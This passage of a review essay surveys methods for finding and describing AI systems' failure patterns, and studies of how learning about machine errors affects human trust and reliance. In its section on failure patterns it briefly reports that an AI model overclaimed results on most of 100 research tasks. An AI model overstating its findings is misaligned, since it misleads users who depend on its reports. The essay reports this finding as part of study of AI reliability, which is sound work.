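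It is odd that the simplest method, a prompt containing only errors, did best, because errors alone don't show whether a topic is especially common among them or just common in the test. The scoring may have helped, because it counts only the best match for each known pattern and doesn't penalise additional false descriptions. In exam maths, where the errors-only prompt did best, every subject was a known failure pattern, so a method could have earned full marks by listing the subjects.

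Stringham and colleagues suspect that an earlier attempt to teach people an LLM's weak spots failed partly because of poor descriptions from IntegrAI, and they ran their own user study. Newer models can still struggle to diagnose errors. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) gave models the logs of AI agents that had failed at a task and asked which step caused the failure. Two versions of GPT-5.6 identified the right step between 25% and 52% of the time.

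### Is the description true?

A description can fit every error in a group and still be wrong about the system. Suppose a search method returns 20 photographs of stop signs in snow, and a self-driving car's software missed the sign in each one. The description "it fails to see stop signs in snow" fits all 20, but the software may have recognised hundreds of other snowy stop signs that the method left out because it was designed to collect errors.

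Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often this happens. They produced 60 groups of photographs for an object-recognition model: 20 from Domino, 20 from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and 20 made up of random errors. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups and wrote down where they thought the model was failing. The researchers collected photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the model's average for that object.

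There were enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. The share that were correct was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only Domino did clearly better than random errors.

The students had no good way of telling which of their descriptions were correct. For groups found by Domino or PlaneSpot, descriptions that fitted at least 15 of a group's 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions. Three students saw each group, but all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups these two methods found.

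A developer who publishes a description without testing it on new cases has a fair chance of publishing a false warning. Some later methods build the test in. *GH-ESD* (2025) first describes possible weaknesses in words, then finds the images that fit and tests statistically whether errors are more common among them. *EvalTree* (2025) uses a language model to name the skill that each test question requires, arranges the skills in a tree from general to specific, and measures performance at every branch. Because the groups include right answers from the start, it is harder to mistake a selection of errors for a weak spot.

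A person can also check which cases belong to a group, though this is slow. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had an annotator label only the cases where an algorithm's predictions were least certain. For several groups of misclassified toxic comments, this achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the labels.

### Do the errors of current models still form groups?

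Today's models are much stronger than GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o. If their remaining errors were scattered at random, there would be nothing left to describe.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the errors are still far from random. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested 17 fast models that choose an AI agent's next action from a list of options, and compared them with the reasoning model GPT-6.1. They focused on cases where a model answered every factual question about a situation correctly but chose a wrong action. All 14 competent fast models failed in this way on the same 141 situations, whereas by chance there should have been no situations where all 14 did. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 88% of all situations but in only 40% of those 141.

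Users need a description of failures that they can apply, which a list of shared hard cases doesn't provide. Li and colleagues found such a description for GPT-6.1 in simulated customer service. When the right next step was to carry out an action, typically a change the customer had just confirmed, the model instead replied to the customer 17% of the time and looked something up again another 5% of the time. These two errors made up 80% of its errors on such steps. An airline's staff could easily remember that the model tends to delay acting after a customer has confirmed a change.

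As models improve, though, more of their apparent errors turn out to be faults in the answer key. In three simulated environments, Li and colleagues worked out the consequences of each action that was marked wrong even though GPT-6.1 had read the facts correctly. Depending on the environment, 34% to 96% of these actions were as good as the official answer. Grouping such "errors" would produce a convincing description of a weakness the model doesn't have.

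Other failure patterns help users decide what to check rather than which cases to doubt. On the 100 research tasks in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 overclaimed in 77. A user can't avoid the problem by choosing tasks carefully, but if she knows about it, she can compare the conclusions with the results. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that every model tested predicted scientific advances too late, with median errors from four months to more than two years. A user could correct for this by moving the predicted dates earlier.

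When Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) clustered the failures of five models in *ProbeLLM*, 32% to 50% still belonged to no cluster. Across successive GPT and Mistral models, the failures formed fewer and tighter clusters, some of them in very specialised subjects such as the hyperfine splitting of energy levels in atoms. A physicist might want to know about that cluster, but most users would never need to.

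There is also some evidence that long reasoning makes errors less consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same questions to models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini at least 30 times, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be split into bias, which comes from giving the same wrong answer each time, and variance, which comes from giving different answers each time. Variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer.

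Errors that occur at random can still form a failure pattern. If a model gets a certain kind of question right half the time, at random, that kind of question still has an error ratio of 1. A warning about it would be justified, even though nobody can predict which answers will be wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found a tendency towards less random errors. In all ten comparisons, a model's wrong answers coincided with each other more often when its reasoning was switched on than when it was off. The studies measure different things, so both results can be true.

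### Looking for errors in a model's internal activity

The Spotlight uses a network's internal activity to find groups of known errors. Probes use this activity to predict errors before anyone knows the right answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used probes on trivia questions. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) applies them to mathematics and programming, and *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) applies them to an agent's calls to other software.

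*LLMs Encode Their Failures* found that difficulty as measured from a model's internal activity differs systematically from difficulty for people. If so, a user's sense of which questions are hard is a poor guide to where the model will fail, and probes of that activity might reveal weaknesses nobody would have thought to look for.

A probe may also detect something as ordinary as the length of the prompt. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that prompt length alone predicts, better than chance, whether a model's code will work, so the study removed the linear effect of length from the model's activity before testing the probe. Length is a nuisance for researchers studying what the model represents, but if the model fails more often on long requests, that might be the study's most useful finding for users.

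*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) shows that such scores are far from an explanation. The study used two small reasoning models on hard mathematics problems. A probe of the models' hidden states distinguished right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier using only simple features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, did nearly as well, at 0.77 to 0.78.

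Some wrong solutions were heading toward a right answer until a single step made one almost impossible to reach. In the larger model, the probe rated 81% of these solutions as more likely right than wrong. No individual probe located that step better than a rule that used only the solution's length to pick a step near the end.

Developers could use a probe to find failure patterns by running it on many unlabelled cases, grouping those with low scores, and describing them as they would describe known errors. They would then have to check a sample by hand, because the low-scoring cases are only suspected errors. Predicting errors doesn't always require a model's internals. Behzad and colleagues used a decision tree to predict an AI's errors.

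### Failures that the test data don't contain

Stringham and colleagues point out that no method can discover a failure in a dataset that has no examples of it. Testing the melanoma network only on clean photographs would not have revealed that ink was a problem. Rare cases are almost as hard to find, because search methods need a minimum group size to avoid reporting individual errors as patterns.

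Some methods write new tests automatically. Huang and colleagues' ProbeLLM uses a language model to write questions and work out the right answers with the help of web search and code. Some questions cover new topics, and others are small variations on questions that the target model has already failed. ProbeLLM then groups the failures into clusters. To describe a cluster, it gives a language model some typical failures along with borderline ones, each paired with the most similar question that the target got right. It found 11 clusters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 2 from existing tests. Most of the clusters it found across the models it examined were new. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) describes a similar approach for models that answer questions about images. A questioner trained to find failures found problems involving 11 skills that no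 competing method had explored.

These searches are limited to questions that the generator can produce and whose answers it can verify. They also don't measure how often users will run into a problem. ProbeLLM looks for questions that the target gets wrong, so the error ratio in its results will usually be much higher than in everyday use, and a cluster may cover a very different share of its questions than of a hospital's patients.

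A search for a system's weaknesses can miss some, so finding none doesn't prove that the system is sound. Any list of known failures may therefore be incomplete, and a user who thinks it is complete could trust the system too much in the cases it leaves out.

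## Does learning that a machine errs lower trust in it or raise it?

People often trust a system less once they learn that it makes mistakes, especially if they watch the mistakes happen. But in some experiments, people who learned why a system erred trusted it more than people who didn't, even when the system hadn't earned that trust. Any explanation of a system's limitations tells people about errors, so it could raise or lower their trust.

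### The camouflaged soldier

Much of the evidence comes from research on simple automated aids, long before chatbots. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma viewed slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army base. The students had to say whether each slide showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid.

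At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it, even if it was reliable, unless the researchers explained why it might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes the task used in earlier experiments. Students saw about 200 slides for three-quarters of a second each, and about half of the slides contained a soldier. For each slide, an aid displayed a red circle for "present" or a green one for "absent". The researchers told the students that the aid was a computer routine that scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being.

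In some of these experiments, students gave their own answer before they saw the aid's. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count on ten slides picked at random, with each correct answer earning them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Some students first learned how many errors they and the aid had made. Of those who learned that the aid had done far better, 81% still chose their own answers.

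According to the review *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, this underreliance disappeared when students got continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own but never saw its individual answers. Seeing the aid get particular slides wrong may therefore have put students off more than simply knowing that it made errors, though the timing of the feedback could also have mattered.

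People can also rely on an aid too much. In another experiment, students saw the aid's verdict before giving their own. They erred 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, and the researchers concluded that overreliance was the bigger problem here. This held whether the aid was accurate 60%, 75% or 90% of the time.

### How a reason for errors can reassure people

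An aid that looks for contrasts can raise a false alarm when a bush or a shadow resembles a person. A student who heard this would have a sensible account of why the aid errs, but with less than a second per slide, she could hardly tell which of its "present" verdicts came from a bush. She might feel better about the aid without being any better at catching its errors.

Learning where a machine errs can justify more trust in its other results. A dermatologist who learns that the melanoma network makes mistakes on photographs with ink marks should trust its results on those photographs less than before, and its results on clean ones more. The danger is that the explanation could make her trust all the results more.

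A general rise in trust helps only if the aid is more accurate than the person. Suppose a student working alone is right on 75% of slides, and an explanation leads her to adopt the aid's answer on another 20% of slides, picked at random. Her accuracy rises by three percentage points if the aid is 90% accurate and falls by three if it is 60% accurate.

*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* similarly reports that people who learned how often an automatic target-recognition system raised false alarms trusted it more than people who didn't, and that it made no difference whether the rate was low or high. Trusting it equally at either rate may have been reasonable, because the researchers kept the system's overall reliability constant, so a system with more false alarms presumably missed fewer targets. But people may have been responding more to being told the rate than to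 the rate itself.

Reassurance can also work when it is false. People who have heard many false alarms tend to ignore the next one or respond to it more slowly. In their 2001 report, Dzindolet and colleagues mention that publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced this "cry wolf" effect, as did gossip that understated the false-alarm rate.

A company could therefore publish a sincere and accurate explanation of why its product errs, see trust rise in a survey, and conclude that it had helped its users. But those users might be accepting more wrong answers than before.

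### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) argue in *Algorithm Aversion* that seeing the algorithm err is an important cause. In their example, a driver who picks a slow route to work will usually shrug it off, but if a GPS picks the slow route, she may be reluctant to use the GPS again.

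They ran five studies with more than 2,300 participants in total. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They received real data about past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how each student had ranked among their classmates on a combined measure of grades, respect from fellow students, and later career success. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

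The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw how accurate they were, another saw how accurate the model was on 15 applicants, a third saw both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's predictions or their own for ten more applicants. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

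The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. Yet participants who had seen it perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. This was true even of people who had watched it outperform the human forecaster. The pattern held whether the human alternative was the participant or, as in one study, a stranger.

Losing some trust after an error is sensible. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that a failure lowers trust by more than a success raises it. This need not be a bias, because simply counting right and wrong answers can produce the same pattern. If a system has been right 18 times out of 20, or 90% of the time, one more right answer would raise its accuracy to 90.5%, while one more wrong answer would lower it to 85.7%, a change nine times as large. The same study found that people partly forgive an error that causes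 no harm. That is harder to defend, since the same fault could cause harm next time.

This defence doesn't apply to Dietvorst's participants, at least those who had seen the model forecast better than a person and still chose the person.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that Dietvorst's paper is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, although other researchers often cite it as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general. They argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, which fits the soldier experiments, where students began by trusting the aid.

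Dietvorst's participants saw the model's prediction and the true result, with no reason given for the difference. The soldier experiments suggest that a reason might have made them more willing to return to the model. But many of the model's errors probably had no pattern that anyone could have explained, because application forms can't reveal everything about someone's later career. An honest explanation would have been that nobody can predict careers very well.

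People were also more likely to use a model if they had some control over it, in later work that two of the three researchers discussed in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*. So people can return to an imperfect system without learning anything new about its errors.

### Hearing about failures and living through them

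*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared experiencing an automated aid's failures with hearing that they could happen. In the study, 24 people operated a simulated process control system, watching over machinery and stepping in when something broke. The aid raised an alarm and offered a diagnosis when there was a fault. During training, some people experienced faults for which the aid gave no alarm. The others were only warned that the aid might fail.

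People who had experienced missed alarms no longer relied on the aid to detect faults, and they overlooked fewer faults when it gave no alarm. But they were no more careful about its diagnoses, and no less likely to act on a wrong one. They seem to have learned that the alarm could fail, but not that the diagnosis could be wrong too.

That learning is fairly specific, which in one way is what a developer should want, because an operator who distrusted everything after one missed alarm would lose the benefit of good diagnoses. But if the diagnoses are also unreliable, she needs to find that out separately. The experiment had only 24 people, so it could have missed a modest effect on how they treated the diagnoses.

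A related experiment, also with 24 people and a simulated control system, measured how much information people looked up before accepting the aid's recommendation. Those who had experienced rare failures in training looked up significantly more. The people who checked least were the most likely to follow a false recommendation.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid instead of looking for other evidence, and that both experts and novices show it. The two findings are compatible if training reduces the bias without eliminating it.

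The people who only heard a warning learned that failures might occur, but not where or when to expect them or what might cause them. That is about the least informative explanation of limitations possible, so these results don't show that telling people about failures is useless.

Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, gave people much more detail. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and adjusts that speed to maintain a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The researchers selected 51 people from 396 applicants and divided them into three matched groups. One group read a realistic description that covered all potential failures, another read an idealised one that left them out, and the third read an incorrect one. The researchers then tracked how people's understanding of the system and trust in it changed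 over time.

Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that even people who started with an incomplete or incorrect picture of the system developed a more realistic one with experience. But the more they had to revise that picture, the less they trusted and accepted the system. The idealised description produced higher trust only at first, and drivers' trust fell steadily as they ran into limits they hadn't expected.

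This suggests that a failure damages trust more when it comes as a surprise. A driver who already knows that the system may lose track of the car ahead on a tight bend has little reason to trust it less when it does. A carmaker that hides known problems to win customers over may therefore gain trust for a few weeks and then lose it.

The result is encouraging for explaining limitations, but trust that lasts after a failure isn't necessarily well calibrated. Understanding, trust and acceptance also don't show whether a driver would brake in time. The experiment can't separate the benefit of knowing specific limits from the benefit of not feeling misled. Researchers have since tested the effect of knowing specific limits more directly by teaching people failure patterns and counting their right and wrong decisions afterward.

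### When a machine fails at something easy

Errors on easy tasks can reduce trust in a machine more than errors on difficult ones. In two experiments from 2006, people searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. Those whose aid erred on easy-to-spot targets then mistrusted it on difficult targets too, and disagreed with it more often than people whose aid had erred only on difficult ones. They also became more willing to report a target on weak evidence, and performed worse overall. The aid's misses and false alarms had similar effects.

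The participants may have reasoned that an aid that fails on easy cases must be hopeless at hard ones. That would be a reasonable inference about a person, since a maths teacher who can't add fractions probably can't do calculus. But different things may be difficult for a machine, so its failure on an easy case can be poor evidence of how it will do on hard ones. The researchers recommended telling operators specifically what an aid can't do, so that they could better judge when it was more accurate than they were.

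AI researchers call a system's abilities "jagged" when it fails at some tasks that people find easy and succeeds at others that people find hard. For example, language models that can summarise vast amounts of text and use dozens of languages have failed to count the letters in common words. If errors on easy tasks destroy trust in such systems, people might stop using them for the tasks where they help most.

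In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 American adults. Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. To keep participants' attention, the researchers paid them ten cents for each correct prediction of whether the tool would succeed.

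Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The researchers drew a random price, and anyone who bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth. Someone who cares only about her average winnings and expects the tool to succeed 90% of the time should bid 45 cents.

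| Failures in ten demonstrations | Average bid | Bid that the demonstrated success rate would justify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

As Anthis and colleagues expected, people bid less after seeing more failures. Going from one failure to five would justify bidding 20 cents less, but people bid only 6 cents less. The low bids could reflect caution, or people's doubts about their own ability to write good instructions. But even if people expected to succeed only 60% as often as in the demonstrations, which would account for the 27-cent bid, their bids should have fallen by 12 cents. In this setting people seem to have reacted too little to the number of errors, the opposite of what algorithm aversion would suggest.

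The kind of error mattered even less. People who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who saw it fail on complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People may now expect AI to fail at some easy tasks while succeeding at harder ones, which could explain why easy errors mattered in the older experiments but not here. In an exploratory analysis, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did react to easy errors. After five failures on simple diagrams, they bid about 9 cents less than participants who followed AI more closely.

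Anthis and colleagues suggest another explanation. They distinguish between whether a tool's errors match what people expect and whether people can clearly see where the errors lie. Unlike a person, a calculator has superhuman arithmetic and no language, but people use one without hesitation because they know what it can do. In the experiment, the tasks appeared in order of complexity, so failures on the simple diagrams were probably about as easy to notice as failures on the complex ones. If that explanation is right, people can accept a system with uneven abilities as long as they know where it fails, and a good limitation explanation could tell them. The researchers propose testing this by giving some participants explicit information about the pattern of errors.

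The older experiments also measured use differently, recording whether people agreed with the aid on particular kinds of case, while this comparison averages the bids on all the new diagrams. Someone who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams might sensibly have bid less for those and more for complex ones, and the average could hide this.

### Trust, its calibration and what people do

Telling people about a system's errors can change how much they trust it overall, how well their trust matches its abilities, and what they do. One of these can change without the others changing.

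The clearest gap is between how much people trust a machine and how often they follow it. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people who received an explanation of an automated aid rated their trust in it at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 5.03 for people who didn't. But the two groups followed its recommendations about equally often, 88% and 86% of the time. When the aid was wrong, people followed it 71% of the time, and the explanation made no difference. Measuring only trust would have made the explanation look successful, although it neither helped nor harmed people's decisions.

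People's behaviour can even contradict their stated preferences. Nearly 275 students took part in the three experiments in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*. They said they favoured automated aids over human ones, yet they were more likely to underuse the automated aids. The mismatch was milder in the diagram experiment. People who saw failures on simple diagrams lowered their expectations of AI significantly more than the other participants did, but they didn't bid significantly less.

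Calibration is harder to measure because the study has to include systems, or kinds of case, that deserve different amounts of trust. Dietvorst's participants chose between the model and themselves for all ten applicants at once, and the students in the coupon experiments had to choose one source for all ten slides. Such a choice can show that people trust an algorithm too little overall, but not whether they could pick out the cases where they should doubt it.

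Some evidence suggests that information about errors can improve calibration. In a simulated combat task, 24 people identified targets with an aid whose reliability changed. The researchers told half of them how reliable it was at each stage, and these people adjusted their decisions to its reliability more appropriately than the others did. But a reliability level covers a whole batch of answers, so they couldn't tell from it which answers to doubt.

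## Does teaching people the failure patterns in advance work?

Teaching people where an AI system fails has improved their decisions in some experiments and made no measurable difference in others. Researchers call this teaching onboarding when it happens before people start working with the system. The results look quite different depending on whether researchers measure how accurate people's decisions are afterwards, how well people predict the system's errors, or how much they trust the system.

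### Do people make better decisions?

A general warning that an AI can be wrong may do little. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people classified samples of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of sample. Participants without the AI misclassified that type 4% of the time. With the AI, the error rate was 35% for participants who received no warning and 32% for those who did. The warning seems to have helped more in a later phase, when the error rates were 24% without it and 15% with it.

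Lessons about failure patterns should do better, because they tell people which cases to double-check. Mozannar and colleagues tested such lessons, using groups of cases found by their IntegrAI algorithm. In each lesson, participants worked on an example with the AI's answer on the screen, then learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then saw a description of the larger group the example belonged to, more examples from it, the accuracy of people and of the AI on that group, and advice on whether to use or ignore the AI there. At the end, they repeated any lessons they had got wrong.

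In one test, people judged whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light. The AI gave an answer and a confidence score, and drew a box around any light it detected. Each group had 50 people from an online panel, who judged 20 photographs per condition. The other test used multiple-choice exam questions from 14 subjects. Participants saw GPT-3.5-turbo's answer with a one-sentence explanation and answered 15 questions per condition.

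| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, practice and feedback only | 80.4% | – |
| People with the AI, full lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

On the traffic light task, people who took the full lessons were right 5.4 percentage points more often than people who had the AI but no lessons. If the lessons had no effect, a difference this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time, after a correction for the number of comparisons. On exam questions, the lessons made no difference.

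It is less clear that the descriptions produced the gain on traffic lights. People in the "practice and feedback only" group worked through examples that Domino had selected, but read no descriptions. They didn't score significantly better than people without lessons, and Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the full lessons did more than make people familiar with the task. But the full lessons beat practice and feedback by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance. Some of the gain may have come from practice at looking at blurred photographs.

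After the lessons, people pressed the "use AI answer" button for 26% of the photographs, up from 17%. Using the AI more can't explain the gain on its own, because someone who always followed the AI would have scored only 79.0%. People must have chosen better when to follow it, or become better at spotting traffic lights themselves.

Mozannar and colleagues also tried showing the relevant recommendation next to each case. People who got both the lessons and the recommendations scored 79.9% on traffic lights. On exam questions, people who got recommendations without lessons scored 69.8%. Both drops could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the recommendations helped on top of the lessons.

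Even the people without lessons had seen a card listing the AI's overall accuracy, the average person's accuracy, and the AI's accuracy on several kinds of case. Both tests therefore compare lessons with a short written explanation of the AI's limitations, and don't measure how much either would help someone who knew nothing about the AI's errors.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested something simpler, a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, classify satellite images, or identify birds. The researchers recruited 225 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 16, mostly for failing an attention check. For each task, one group had no AI, another had an AI, and a third had the AI with descriptions of where it performed poorly.

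Each person judged 30 cases. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its mistakes. It was wrong on 1 of 20 ordinary cases but on 7 of 10 cases from two groups where it was weak, such as reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The descriptions appeared beside those ten cases, so participants did not learn the patterns in advance or have to work out which cases fit them.

People who had the AI with descriptions did better than people without any AI on two of the tasks. The improvement was somewhere between 6 and 22 percentage points for hotel reviews and between 0 and 16 for birds. There was no significant difference for satellite images. But this comparison combines the benefit of the AI with the benefit of the descriptions. Adding descriptions to the AI did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the tasks.

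The descriptions themselves clearly helped in one case, a pair of similar woodpeckers that the AI usually confused. People who had the AI without descriptions did significantly worse on these birds than people who had no AI, because they accepted its wrong answers. People who had the AI with descriptions did about as well as people working alone. So the participants could already tell the woodpeckers apart, and the descriptions stopped them from deferring to the AI when it was wrong.

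Cabrera and colleagues also suggest that descriptions help in a second way. People given descriptions seemed to follow the AI more on the 20 ordinary cases, perhaps because knowing where it failed made it seem more dependable elsewhere. Following it more would help on these cases, since the AI was right on 19 of the 20. However, the study reports significant differences on them only in comparison with people who worked without the AI. With about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect of the descriptions, but it doesn't establish one.

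### Do people get better at predicting the AI's errors?

Stringham and colleagues suspected that the exam experiment had used the wrong measure. They repeated it, but asked people whether they would use the AI to answer each question instead of asking them to answer it themselves. Participants could reply yes, no or uncertain. They did this for 20 questions, took lessons based on the same descriptions as before, and then did it again for the same 20 questions.

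Of the 20 participants, 18 improved. Such a large average improvement would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0009), and its standardised size was large by convention (Cohen's d = 0.88). Participants without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points on average and the others gained 11, so people who knew less about language models may have had more to learn.

This evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of seeing the questions a second time. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers turned to people they knew after online workers in a pilot gave nonsensical reasons and misunderstood the instructions. Friends are probably more attentive than strangers, and perhaps more eager for a study to succeed.

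The scoring is another problem, because an answer counted as correct if it agreed with what the lessons had taught. Stringham and colleagues included five questions that matched none of the descriptions, to see whether people would apply the lessons too widely. Scores on these questions rose from 0% to 63%. The correct answer seems to have been "uncertain", meaning that no lesson applied, and nobody had any reason to give that answer before the lessons.

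Five questions are a quarter of the 20-question test, so a 63-point rise on them adds about 16 points to the average score. That could account for most of the average gain, which was somewhere between 11 and 20 points. Recognising when a lesson doesn't apply is useful, but it's a different skill from knowing when the AI will fail.

On the other questions, the results varied widely by subject.

| Subject | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
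|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Scores rose in nine subjects, all of which the descriptions mentioned except business ethics. Scores fell in the four subjects at the bottom of the table, none of which the descriptions mentioned. Stringham and colleagues suspect that people applied the descriptions to subjects they didn't cover. Participants predicted that the AI would fail on moral scenarios in 16 answers before the lessons and in only 3 afterwards. They may have treated moral scenarios as a kind of sociology, which the lessons had presented as a strength of the AI. People seem to have made the opposite mistake with statistics and machine learning, expecting failure because the lessons had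 warned about mathematical questions.

The lessons could therefore make users better at judging the AI on the topics covered but worse on neighbouring ones. Some participants still predicted correctly only 25% of the time after the lessons.

### Should a study measure predictions or decisions?

Stringham and colleagues argue that teaching can work even when people's final answers don't become more accurate. A student may learn that the AI is unreliable on a topic but know too little about the topic to give a better answer herself. She may even follow the AI when she knows it is probably wrong, because her own guess would be no better.

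*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on a set of questions where the AI had low confidence, people who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time. Teaching everyone to reject those suggestions would have left most people with a different wrong answer.

Accuracy can also rise when people have learned nothing about where the AI fails, because following an AI that is usually right more often is enough to raise it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time. The differences between conditions were almost exactly what one would expect if people had just agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

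A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose there are two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. If people follow this AI 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, they are right in

0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 55% of cases.

If they follow it 80% of the time, again without regard to whether it is right, they are right in

0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 65% of cases.

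Their accuracy has risen by ten points, but they now accept 80% of the AI's errors instead of 60%. This is not a success for anyone who cares about those errors in particular, as a hospital might.

The weakness of predictions is that people don't have to act on them. In Stringham and colleagues' study, a participant could say that she wouldn't use the AI for a maths question without having to do the maths herself. Faced with the question and a deadline, she might well use it. A high score shows that she understood the lesson, but not that she would act on it.

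The link between the two also depends on what else people can do. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes earlier research in which teams did better when people accurately understood the AI's strengths and weaknesses, even though the AI itself was no better. Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game had a button that always gave the right answer, but exam experiments offer nothing like it. Outside experiments, people who distrust the AI's answer often have other options too, and a test that forces them to choose an answer on the spot doesn't measure whether they know when to use those options.

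It seems necessary to measure both whether people can predict the AI's errors and whether their decisions improve. People who can't predict the errors haven't learned the failure patterns. If they can predict them but their decisions don't improve, something else is the problem. Finding it requires recording both when people follow or override the AI and how often their own answer is correct when they override it.

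### What happens to trust?

In Cabrera and colleagues' experiments, descriptions of the AI's weak spots didn't significantly change how much people said they trusted it, how helpful they found it, or whether they would use it again. This was true even on the bird task, where the descriptions changed what people did.

A larger study found that people who learned about a limitation said they trusted the AI slightly more than people who learned very little. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK the results of an AI that looks for melanoma in photographs of skin. Each person saw 15 cases, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map. They rated how much they trusted each result and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy. People could earn a bonus for the best accuracy estimates. They did not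 have to decide what to do about a mole, so the study measured stated trust, not reliance.

The researchers varied the introduction. One group saw no example results, another saw two confident ones, a third saw two unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The limitation group also saw one of each, and learned that small changes to a photograph, such as rotating, blurring or brightening it, could greatly change the AI's result for the same lesion.

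Average trust in the individual results, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 73.1 in the limitation group and 66.8 in the group that saw no examples. The difference fell from 6.3 to 5.7 points after the researchers adjusted for people's general tendency to trust AI and their background knowledge.

This doesn't show that learning about the limitation raised trust. The group that saw the same mix of examples without learning about the limitation averaged 71.2, which is not significantly different from 73.1. Most of the gap may therefore come from the examples, or from having more information of any kind. No other group's trust ratings differed significantly from the limitation group's, although people who had seen only confident examples gave lower estimates of the AI's accuracy. Scores on a longer questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole didn't differ reliably between groups after the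 same adjustments.

Still, people who had just learned how fragile the AI was trusted its results no less than anyone else. This might reassure a company that worries about losing customers by admitting to such a weakness. Customers have less reason to be reassured, since a warning that doesn't change their trust may not change their behaviour either.

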